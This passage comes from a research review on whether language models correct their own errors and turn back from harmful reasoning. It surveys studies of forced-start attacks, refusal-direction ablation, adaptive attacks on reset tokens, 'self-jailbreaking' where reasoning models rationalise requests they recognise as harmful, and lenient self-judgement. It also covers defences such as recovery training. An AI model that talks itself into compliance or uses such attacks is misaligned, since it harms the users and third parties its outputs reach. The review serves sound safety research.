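Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while the model processes its own error should make its internal state resemble the one it has when the user is wrong. On faulty GSM8K solutions, this raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, and a larger multiple raised it to 31.4%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. The speaker's role therefore influences whether the model corrects the error, but subtracting $d$ closed less than half of the gap in Llama. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mostly through another mechanism. The direction also does not show who actually wrote the text, since the experimenter supplied the error in both conditions.

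Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after an error in its own text 12% of the time on average with its reasoning mode off, and 84% of the time with it on. This is encouraging for self-correction in general, but it doesn't automatically extend to safety. Latif and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in another small Qwen3 model made its answers to harmful requests less safe.

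A model can also have a small blind spot and still fail often, because the measure is a ratio. On the hardest problems, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs got 48.9% right when the error was in its own text and 49.1% right when the error was in the user's. Its blind spot was close to zero even though it failed about half the time in both cases.

All these figures are for inserted errors. To test natural errors, Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each one to the model that had made it as if a user had written it. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of problems. They could evidently have caught these errors in their own output but didn't. The test can't determine whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the remaining 90% or so or failed to use it, so the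 figure is a lower bound on the share of natural errors a model could fix. Still, changing the apparent speaker helped little with natural errors, although it had helped a lot with inserted ones.

### Recognizing a bad thought and continuing it anyway

Reasoning models write far more text than the short errors in Tsui's benchmark, and that gives a bad start more room to take hold. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* tested this with four kinds of text:

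- rambling with no content specific to the problem
- reasoning about an entirely different question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- reasoning about the right question that contains mistakes and ends in a wrong answer.

The researchers mainly tested five of DeepSeek's R1-trained models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they showed a model a question and one of these passages and asked whether the passage was useful. In the other, they placed the same passage at the start of the model's own reasoning trace and left the trace unfinished so that the model could change course.

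Most of the models were good at judging passages of reasoning. They spotted nearly all the rambling and most of the irrelevant reasoning, and larger models did better. Only passages with mistakes gave them serious trouble, understandably, since finding a mistake can be as hard as solving the problem. But the models did badly with every kind of passage when it was inserted into their own reasoning. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. The largest models recognized irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly, yet it was among the most damaging things to insert.

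The comparison gives the judges some advantage, because the researchers told the model what kind of fault to look for, such as whether the passage had solved a different question from the one given. In its own trace, the model would have had to think to check for this itself. But a model that turns back from a forced start has to do the same, so the gap is the relevant result. A model's success at recognizing a harmful passage it is shown is therefore poor evidence that it would abandon the same passage halfway through writing it.

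Larger models were sometimes worse at recovering. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other model families had a similar pattern. The effect was weaker with longer insertions, and size made little difference with complete passages. The paper reports a similar trend for injected harmful requests. Perhaps larger models are better at picking up a pattern from a short sample and continuing it. Struppek and colleagues' results with forced starts also suggest that scale doesn't guarantee better recovery.

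The researchers also read 60 of the 70-billion-parameter model's outputs after short irrelevant insertions, 30 successes and 30 failures. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed in its trace that it was working on the wrong question. In 9 it recovered only in the final response, and 5 were lucky guesses. In 28 of the failures, it continued in the style of the inserted text.

Measuring recovery by looking for words like "wait" can overstate it. In 29 of the 30 failures, the model stopped to question its work at least once, but it checked a step within the wrong problem and never checked whether it was solving the right one. The safety equivalent would be a model that pauses in the middle of dangerous instructions to check the quantities.

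Adding a cue helped less here than in Tsui's experiments. Placing "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for passages with mistakes and for complete passages about an altered question, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. For the other kinds of passage, the gain was 2 to 13 points. An instruction in the prompt to spot and correct mistakes changed almost nothing. One likely reason the cue helped less than in Tsui's experiments is that it may be too weak to redirect a model after a long passage. Tsui's easier errors were a sentence or a short solution, while these passages could be entire reasoning traces.

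### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer without correcting its reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted an arithmetic mistake at the start of a model's trace and let it continue. In their main example, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. In the inserted text, three plus four equals six. The model then calculates that ten eggs are left and concludes in its trace that she earns $20. In its final answer, however, it adds three and four to make seven and gives the correct figure of $18, without mentioning the discrepancy.

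The three R1 models tested, all from the DeepSeek family, usually corrected their mistakes silently. On GSM8K problems, 55% to 78% of their outputs had a wrong conclusion in the trace but a right final answer. They corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B made open corrections in 42.7% of cases and silent ones in 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues believe that the models detect the error internally without writing about it, which they call a hidden critique ability. They tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the answers to a famous benchmark, but the R1 models still recovered silently in 69% to 72% of cases after GPT-5 rewrote the problems with new numbers and settings. The second was that the models ignored the faulty trace and solved the problem afresh. When the researchers hid the question, leaving only the trace to work from, the rates fell,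 but only to between 41% and 67%.

The second test doesn't quite settle whether the model detects the error, because it could get the right answer by simply redoing the sum. With the question hidden, the trace still includes the facts that the woman eats three eggs and bakes with four. A model writing out a solution from that trace will reach "3 + 4 =", and 7 is by far the most likely continuation.

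Models do seem to have some internal signal connected with error. Phan and colleagues compared activations from silently corrected outputs with those from ordinary correct ones and called the average difference the critique vector. Its nearest words in the models' vocabularies include "Wait", "wrongly" and "Nope". Adding the vector improved the models' ability to find errors in other people's mathematical solutions by about 5 percentage points, and subtracting it made them worse. With inserted errors, adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it cut accuracy to just over 50%. It is still unclear how much of the silent recovery depends on this signal and how much is plain recalculation.

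The models rarely recovered from their own errors. The share of outputs with wrong reasoning and a right answer was at most 1.9% on the original GSM8K problems and at most 0.4% on a harder set of mathematics problems. These percentages overstate the contrast with inserted errors, because the models seldom reasoned wrongly. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its trace on 17.5% of GSM8K problems and then gave the right answer to 1.9% of the total, so it recovered from about 11% of its wrong traces, the best rate of any model on either set. The same model recovered silently from at least 55% of the inserted errors, so the difference is still large, at about fivefold.

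### What an inserted error tests

Inserted errors are convenient because the experimenter knows where they are and can give every model the same ones. But they are a biased sample that makes self-correction look easier than it is. If the inserted error is that three plus four makes six, any competent model that redoes the sum will get it right. When a model has made a natural error, it may well make the same one again when it reworks the problem.

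Simple recalculation could produce most of the gap by itself. Suppose that $q$ is the chance that a model gets a particular problem wrong, that $q$ varies from problem to problem, and that a second attempt is independent of the first. If an experimenter inserts an error into every problem, the average chance that the second attempt is also wrong is $E[q]$. Natural errors, however, come mostly from problems with a high $q$, and for those the chance is

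$$\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]}.$$

Suppose a model does every problem twice and never detects an error. It has a 1% chance of error on the 90% of problems that are easy and an 80% chance on the 10% that are hard. Then $E[q] = 0.089$, so its second attempt is right after 91% of inserted errors. For natural errors, the ratio $E[q^2]/E[q]$ is 0.72, so its second attempt is right after only 28%.

Mistakes from another model should fall somewhere in between, and the evidence roughly fits. The faulty passages in the unhelpful-thoughts study came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model related to the ones being tested. The tested models had trouble recognizing the faults and lost much of their accuracy after the passages were inserted, whereas the crude arithmetic errors in Phan and colleagues' study did comparatively little harm.

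Whether recovery from inserted text is a good test of safety depends on the threat. If an attacker controls only the prompt, the model produces any unsafe reasoning itself, and the same tendencies that produced it would have to correct it. High recovery rates from inserted text are weak evidence of how well the model would do that. If the attacker forces the start of the model's output, that start is itself inserted text, so the test is sound for that threat.

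A model's average recovery rate on errors that experimenters insert will tend to overstate how often it recovers from text that an attacker chooses. Experimenters insert errors that are easy to generate and score, such as a wrong sum. An attacker can try many openings and keep the ones the model is least likely to reject.

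## Do those doubts carry over to harmful requests?

They do, but for a different reason. In mathematics, the main problem was that models didn't detect their mistakes. They detect harmful requests much more reliably, but reasoning models often comply even after detecting the harm.

There are three reasons to expect self-correction to work better for safety than for arithmetic. A dangerous request may be easier to spot than a slip in a calculation. The model can refuse without finding the right answer. The request also stays in the user's message, whatever an attacker writes after it.

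Roughly speaking, a model has to do three things to recover, so its chance of recovery is

$$P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{turns back} \mid \text{notices}) \times P(\text{answers well} \mid \text{turns back}).$$

All three reasons for optimism concern the first and last factors. Most of the bad news concerns the middle one.

### Noticing harm and noticing error

Models rarely miss the harm in a blunt request. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) asked three reasoning models to label 313 harmful requests as safe or unsafe, and the models chose "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. This does not show that the models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because every request in the set was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

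Wrong reasoning is harder to spot than a harmful request. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, models were much worse at recognizing a wrong solution than at solving the same problem. They were also far better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, so they may tend to approve any passage that addresses the right question. A harmful request is usually recognizable from its topic, but a wrong solution can look right until someone checks the steps.

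In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason why accurate self-criticism should lead to better answers. In their account, the model's context contains its earlier responses, each with a score from a critic, which may be the model itself. The model uses these scores to write a better response without changing its weights. They prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can do this in a simplified task where each response is a list of numbers.

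In the simplest case there are two earlier responses, and the critic prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. One step of learning from that preference shifts the model's prediction by

$$2\eta\,\beta_2\,(y_1 - y_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta_2$ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the current prediction gets closer to $y_2$. The prediction therefore moves away from the response the critic disliked and towards the one it preferred. If the critic has them the wrong way round, the prediction moves the wrong way. Suppose that $y_1$ really is better, that the prediction starts equally close to both, and that the critic is right with probability $q$. The average shift is then

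$$\eta\,(2q-1)\,(y_1 - y_2),$$

which is zero if the critic is guessing. The theorem only establishes that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training produces them. Still, it fits what Huang and colleagues found in mathematics, where the models were poor critics and review made their answers worse.

Wang and colleagues expected self-correction to work well on harmful requests because harm is relatively easy to recognize. They tested two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each model answered an attacked request, checked its answer, and then answered again with the check in its context. The checks were usually close to 100% accurate. For Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 1% with one attack and from 90% to 0% with another, but only from 91% to 29% with a third. For Llama 2, it fell to zero with all three attacks, but a short safety reminder in the prompt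 did just as well.

Vicuna's improvement is much larger than the typical gain from review in mathematics, and it is good evidence that models can criticize harmful answers accurately. However, the researchers told the model to check each finished answer, which doesn't happen in a forced start.

### Moral self-correction

Research on "moral self-correction" has the same limitation. The term comes from a 2023 Anthropic study by Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They found that models trained on human feedback could avoid harmful outputs, such as stereotyped answers, when instructed to. This ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and generally improved with model size and more of that training. They attributed it to the models' skill at following instructions and their understanding of concepts such as bias and discrimination.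 On that account, a model given no such instruction can draw only on its understanding of the concepts.

Later studies have been less optimistic. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) found that the instructions helped most when the model already ranked the right answer first. It also proposed that the correction is superficial, improving the output more than the model's internal states. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reported that models were neither morally sensitive nor good at using external feedback. The finding about feedback is surprising, given how much external feedback helped in the reasoning studies.

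*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examines the training texts that researchers use to strengthen moral self-correction. It concludes that the texts work through shortcuts in their phrasing, and that these shortcuts interfere when a model has to learn both to correct immoral output and to diagnose what is wrong with it. If so, a model can learn to produce a more acceptable answer without getting better at identifying what was wrong with the first one.

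The result most relevant to an attack is in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), by Liu, Mao and colleagues. They repeatedly told a 7-billion-parameter model to make a text less toxic. The text improved, then levelled off within six rounds on average. In another run, they replaced the instruction with an immoral one in rounds 2, 5 and 8. Each time, however many moral instructions had come before, the model's internal state immediately became much more toxic, as measured by its similarity to a direction that a toxicity classifier had learned. Liu, Mao and colleagues call the moral state "irreversible" only in the sense that it lasts while the instructions stay moral. A forced start isn't an instruction, but it is the most recent text in the context, and this experiment gives little reason to think that earlier good behaviour would protect a model from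 it.

### An easy answer and a visible request

The second reason for optimism holds up well. A model that spots harm can use much the same refusal for almost any request, whereas a model that spots an error in its answer to a hard mathematics problem still has to find the right answer, and may not be able to. Wang and colleagues found that a model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to improve its answers even with a perfect critic. But their test used multiple-choice questions about social bias, where the model still had to pick the right option, so it isn't evidence that small models have difficulty refusing.

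The drawback is that an easy refusal is also easy to overuse.

The third reason is weaker, because the question stays visible in mathematics too, and models in the experiments with unhelpful thoughts still followed inserted reasoning about something else. The same paper includes a safety version of this test. The user asks a harmless question, such as a mathematics problem. The researchers insert one of 200 harmful requests into the model's trace, with a short text urging the model to answer it, and let the model continue. They count the model as robust if it refuses the harmful request or answers the user's question.

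In each of the three model families tested, the smallest model, with about 7 billion parameters, was the most robust. It also went back to the user's question most often, so at least part of its advantage came from ignoring the inserted text and not from recognizing harm. But when the researchers put almost the same text in the user's message instead, the larger DeepSeek models were more robust, so resistance to harmful prompts didn't predict resistance to harmful thoughts, even within one family.

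The visible request in this test was harmless, so looking back at it would only have reminded the model what it was supposed to be doing. When the visible request is harmful, as it is in an ordinary forced start, looking back gives the model a reason to refuse. That should help, as long as the model doesn't explain the reason away.

### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

Yong and Bach found that reasoning models often explain away their doubts about harmful requests, even without an attacker. They call this "self-jailbreaking". For example, a reader might ask the library chatbot who the murderer is. In its reasoning trace, the chatbot notes that it must not give away endings, but then suggests that the reader is probably a reviewer who has finished the book, though the request didn't mention a review. It then names the murderer.

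Yong and Bach tested nine open-weight models whose developers had trained them to reason about mathematics, science or code. Before that training, the original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 requests. Afterwards, the rate was between 60% and 95%. The standard was strict, since one useful detail in an otherwise unhelpful answer made it count as harmful. Self-jailbreaking occurred in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, depending on the model, so it explains only part of the increase. One group of models was trained on just 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the common excuses in them, so these models had apparently come up with the excuses themselves.

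In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. This high rate is partly due to the definition of self-jailbreaking, which Yong and Bach's instructions to the judge model give as rationalizing a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful. The labelling test is better evidence of awareness, since it doesn't depend on that definition and the models did almost perfectly on it.

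To find out what the excuses do, Yong and Bach measured two directions in the activations of one 7-billion-parameter model, one for its tendency to comply and one for the perceived harm of the request. In 102 hand-checked cases, they compared each excuse in the trace with a version of the same sentence that the model had rewritten until it contained no excuse. On their scale, the excuse raised compliance by 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten sentence changed compliance by only −0.2 and perceived harm by only 0.1.

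The absolute level of perceived harm is hard to interpret because it depends on how the direction is computed. With one method, the model appeared to represent the requests as safe from the start, and with another, as unsafe. In the trace that Yong and Bach examined most closely, though, perceived harm fell at the excuses with either method. The model's judgement that a request is harmful can evidently change during generation. The model's own text can weaken it, and an attacker's text presumably can too.

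When Yong and Bach changed the model's activations to raise perceived harm just after an excuse, it refused more often. The model could therefore still switch to refusing at that point, but the extra refusals depended on the intervention.

A much simpler remedy was to add 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 training examples and retrain the model. The table gives the attack success rates.

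| Type of request | Without safety examples | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| The same requests with a forced start | 92.1% | 14.6% |
| A varied collection of attacks | 90.7% | 19.7% |

The improvement on forced starts is encouraging because the safety examples contained only plain requests. But a forced start still roughly tripled the retrained model's failure rate. More examples of the same kind would probably not help much. In a similar experiment with a Llama model, the attack success rate on the varied collection was 24.6% with 50 examples and 21.4% with all 1,000.

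The training didn't stop the excuses either. About 37% of the retrained model's safe outputs still contained one, but the model refused anyway. This is a form of recovery, and it supports the idea that a model can refuse even after making mistakes in its reasoning. But it also means the model became less compliant without getting much better at judging its own reasoning, and a persuasive enough excuse might still lead it to comply.

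### Where a reasoning model decides to refuse

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point in the reasoning trace where the outcome is settled. They gave four open-weight models 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Each model wrote five traces per request, then five answers from each trace. Answers from the same trace agreed much more than answers from different traces, so the reasoning does affect whether the model refuses.

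They then picked 32 requests for which the outcome depended heavily on the trace, and had two of the models restart from every sentence. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, the first few sentences mostly determined the outcome, and often the first sentence alone did. For one request, two opening sentences that restated it in almost the same words led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 out of 1. The same two openings had a similar effect on a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained in the same way (1.00 and 0.13).

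The researchers chose these 32 requests because the trace mattered so much for them, so most refusals may not depend on a single sentence. But the result is evidence against recovery in these models. If slightly rewording a model's first thought reverses its verdict, the model probably hasn't weighed the request, and forcing the start of the trace replaces that first thought.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reached its decisions more gradually. That may be related to why its larger sibling, GPT-OSS-120B, resisted forced starts in its trace so well in Struppek and colleagues' tests. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with rewards for reasoning about safety policies, while the DeepSeek-trained models learned to reason by imitating another model's traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't work like it. They also note that the models they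 compared differ in size, so the comparison can't show that training is the cause.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) appear to place the decision near the end of the trace instead. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it at every token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models intend to refuse, but that something suppresses this intention just before the answer.

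But the classifier may be detecting harmful topics rather than an intention to refuse, because all its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and all its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations. A high score in the middle of the trace would then not show that the model planned to refuse. This reading also fits better with Yamaguchi and colleagues' results, since the same DeepSeek-trained Llama model appears in both studies. If the first few sentences often settle the outcome, the late drop may reflect a decision made earlier.

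Yin and colleagues also have causal evidence of suppression. They found that a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, lowered the refusal score at the end of the trace. Disabling those heads cut the success rate of attacks on poorly aligned models to below 10%. Like the artificial increase in perceived harm, this shows that the models could still refuse, even at that late stage, but didn't do so on their own.

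Refusal in reasoning models does not seem to depend on just one direction in the activations. Earlier research found that removing a single direction from ordinary chat models reliably disables refusal with little other damage. When Yamaguchi and colleagues tried this on their four reasoning models, harmful compliance rose in all of them, but less reliably, and the models typically lost 5% to 30% of their performance on harmless reasoning tasks.

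### Judging its own words

Another reason for doubt is that a model may judge text in its own turn too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes and tool use. The models rated the same action more leniently when it appeared as something they had just done than when it appeared in a user's message. In one experiment, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a malicious instruction when the change appeared as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 when the leak appeared in a user's message, and 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Allowing more reasoning did not consistently help.

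This is limited evidence against self-correction. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had. Telling the model that it was the author had little effect. When an attacker forces the start of a response, the model didn't write that text, so it might judge it fairly if it stopped to do so. The bias is a bigger problem when an attacker controls only the prompt and the model writes the unsafe opening itself.

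Tsui's 64.5% blind spot, by contrast, did appear with inserted text. The results probably differ because Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, while Tsui's models had to object without being asked.

### Requests chosen to be hard

An attacker can choose requests whose harm is hard to notice, whereas nobody selects a model's ordinary arithmetic mistakes that way. For example, a reader who wants to know how a novel ends could ask the library chatbot which characters would be available for a sequel instead of asking who the murderer is.

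In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found average safety scores of 95% to 100% when the harmful request was stated outright, but about 40% to 60% when the model had to infer it. The models could usually infer harmless requests of the same kind, so failure to understand doesn't explain the gap.

Harm is therefore easiest to recognize, compared with arithmetic error, when requests are blunt, and researchers test blunt requests most often. Even then, a model that recognizes 95% to 99% of 313 requests misses between 3 and 16. That accuracy would be excellent on a mathematics test, but an attacker needs only one missed request and can reuse it.

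## Can worked examples teach a model to turn back?

Worked examples can teach a model to turn back from forced starts, at least from ones that resemble its training data. It is less clear whether they teach it to turn back from unsafe text it wrote itself. In each example, an answer or a reasoning trace begins badly and then recovers, and the model learns to imitate the recovery. Several groups have reported large gains from only a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

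### Why ordinary safety training stops at the first words

Qi and colleagues measured how far into an answer safety training reaches. They took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer from another model, and ran Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model through the answers one token at a time. At each position $k$, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

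$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})\,\log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})},$$

where $h$ is the harmful answer and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, and a pair of Gemma models had the same pattern. Once a harmful answer is under way, then, the chat model expects much the same continuation as a model with no safety training.

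Standard training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't write ones that start helping with a burglary and then refuse. In reward-based training, the model gets scores for its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could earn a penalty. In the extreme case, a model could give zero probability to the first word of a harmful answer and still be certain to continue the answer if someone else supplied that word. It would look perfectly safe in any test that didn't supply the start of the answer.

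Qi and colleagues' attempt to protect the chat model from harmful fine-tuning supports the same diagnosis. They penalized changes to the model's predictions strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for later ones. Training on 100 harmful examples then raised the attack success rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A provider that sells fine-tuning could use this defence, but someone with a copy of the weights would leave out the penalty.

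### Examples that start badly

Qi and colleagues addressed this by writing the missing examples. Each one combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. For the library chatbot, an example might read "Of course! The murderer turns out to I'd rather not spoil the ending." Neither human writers nor the model would normally produce such text, because the refusal starts mid-sentence.

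They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless requests $x'$ and the model's own original answers $y'$ to them. The training minimized

$$-0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;-\; 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y' \mid x')\big].$$

Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The model is only conditioned on the harmful text, so it learns to produce the refusal and not the harmful start. The table gives the attack success rates after forced starts of different lengths.

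| Length of forced start | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also reduced the success rate of an attack that optimizes text in the prompt, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same kinds of request. This improvement is smaller, but the training examples contained nothing like this attack.

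All the forced starts in the table are shorter than the longest ones in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that after a harmful start of 500 tokens, longer than any in training, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with this kind of training refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the dataset, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. The test checked only the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so it would have missed any later correction. Even so, the training evidently carries over to starts much longer than those in the examples, but only about half the time.

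Later training can also remove the skill. Qi and colleagues found that their model held up better than the original under harmless fine-tuning, though harmful fine-tuning still broke it. In the *Any-Depth Alignment* tests, however, 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning cut the Gemma model's refusals after a 100-token forced start from 90% to 10%. A company that adapts a model for customer service could lose most of this protection without noticing unless it repeats the forced-start tests.

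### A token for starting again

A model that has learned from these examples still leaves the harmful text in its answer. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adds a reset token to the vocabulary so that the system can remove that text. When the model produces the token, it writes a new answer, and the system deletes everything up to and including the token before returning the output. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the second answer, which may help it identify what to avoid.

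This deals with the problem of turning back too late only if the system withholds the text until the answer is complete. A service that displays each word immediately shows readers the text before deleting it, and anyone running the model privately can read the deleted text too.

The training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the researchers use a safety classifier to find a point at which an unsafe answer has become recognizably unsafe, and train the model to continue from there with a reset and a safe answer. In the preference stage, the model learns from pairs of outputs to make one more likely than the other:

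- after an unsafe start, it should prefer resetting and answering safely to carrying on
- given a safe answer, it should prefer that answer to one that starts safely, resets and then turns unsafe.

The supervised stage taught the models by imitation what a reset looks like, but they rarely used one after that stage alone. On 1,033 harmful requests with no forced start, the Llama model reset 0.2% of the time and the Gemma model 2.4%. These rates rose to 49.9% and 60.6% after the preference stage, which explicitly favoured resetting over carrying on.

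The next table compares the fully trained models with versions that received the same data without resets. Each figure is the share of harmful responses.

| Test | Gemma 2B, ordinary | Gemma 2B, reset | Llama 8B, ordinary | Llama 8B, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Forced start | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| Automated rewriting of prompts | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
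| Adaptive attack on resetting | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the adaptive attacker knows the weights and the method but cannot insert or block the reset token directly. The attack searches for prompt text that draws out a harmful answer while keeping resets unlikely. It succeeded less often than the prompt-rewriting attack, which was not designed to account for resets, so its 21% success rate is not the worst case for the Llama model.

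The prompt-rewriting result also shows a weakness of resetting itself. Llama reset in 84.5% of those outputs, yet 37.0% of the final responses were harmful. These figures add up to 121.5%, so at least 21.5% of the outputs were harmful even after a reset. This makes sense because a reset discards the answer but not the prompt, so the second attempt is exposed to the same attack as the first. After a forced start, by contrast, the prompt is a plain request that the model would normally refuse. Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider could return a fixed refusal whenever the model resets, which would close this gap.

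Repeated attempts can also still draw out an unsafe answer. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each plain request, the Llama model with resets gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of the requests, compared with 66% for the ordinary version.

Some of the improvement may not come from resetting. When Zhang and colleagues made the reset token much less likely at run time, the Llama model's share of unsafe answers to plain requests doubled to roughly 3%, still below the ordinary model's 5.2%. If that change eliminated most resets, more than half of the improvement came from something else the model learned from the examples.

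Later methods aim to discard less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains a model to go back to any earlier point and replace only the part that broke a rule, so that it doesn't discard several pages over one toxic phrase. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model specify the type of violation and how much to remove. These refinements matter more for an occasional lapse in a long, otherwise harmless answer than for a forced start, where the whole answer must be discarded.

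### Correcting a reasoning trace

*AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reasoning models. Earlier safety datasets contained flawless traces that identify the danger and end in a refusal, so a model could learn what a good trace looks like without learning how to correct a bad one. Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite existing traces to include a mistake and its correction. In 800 "temptation-correction" examples, the reasoning starts to rationalize a harmful request, then identifies the danger and ends in a refusal. In 200 "hesitation-correction" examples, the reasoning nearly leads to refusing a harmless request, then identifies that as a mistake and ends in a helpful answer.

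They motivate this with a "snowball effect", in which a small deviation grows as the trace continues. When they scored each step of the traces for safety, the average got steadily worse. But they had selected traces that began safely and led to a harmful answer, so some decline was certain. A gradual decline in the average can also come from sudden changes at different points in different traces, so the result is compatible with the evidence that single sentences can decide the outcome.

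The recovery test used 150 safe traces. A stronger model inserted a shift towards compliance into each trace, and each tested model had to continue from there. The table gives the attack success rates. STAR-1 is a safety dataset of the same size whose traces contain no mistakes.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1 7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 30.0% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 flawless traces | 54.7% | 12.7% |
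| AdvChain, 1,000 corrected traces | 9.3% | 8.7% |

Safety examples can improve recovery even when they contain no bad starts, as Yong and Bach's did, so the comparison with STAR-1 helps show what the corrections themselves add. For the DeepSeek model, they clearly add a great deal. For Qwen3-4B, the datasets differ by six requests out of 150, which could easily be chance. Examples of recovery may help most when a model is poorly aligned to begin with.

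Zhu and colleagues call their test adaptive, but it doesn't target anything specific to AdvChain. Its bad turns are also made in much the same way as those in the training data, by having a stronger model write them into safe traces. The models may therefore do worse on bad turns of a different kind.

Unlike Qi and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues train the model to produce the whole trace, including the temptation, so it learns to rationalize a harmful request and then stop. That is a strange thing to teach an open-weight model. The safety scores depend only on the final answer, so they would not reflect any harmful detail in the trace.

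### Building in regular checks

A model that has to interrupt itself must produce an unlikely word at the right moment. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training the model to check its text at regular intervals. They used a small classifier to label each stretch of about 100 words in the pretraining text as safe or unsafe, inserted the label after the stretch, and ended the text after any unsafe label. A model trained this way labels its own output as it writes and stops after an unsafe label, so the check doesn't depend on the model first detecting a problem.

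Models with 1.7 billion parameters complied unsafely after 64.2% of forced starts when trained without labels, 17.7% when labels appeared only in the later fine-tuning, and 7.5% when they appeared in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Labels in pretraining alone did not lower this rate (65.5%), presumably because the models learned to answer without them during ordinary fine-tuning. But the forced starts were only a few words long, and a model that checks every 100 words can write a lot before the next check.

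The fine-tuning data included recovery examples like Qi and colleagues', apparently for every model in the comparison. If so, the 64.2% suggests that a few such examples in a large general mixture did little for the model without labels. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, gave their examples a fifth of the weight in a short extra round of training on a model that already refused well.

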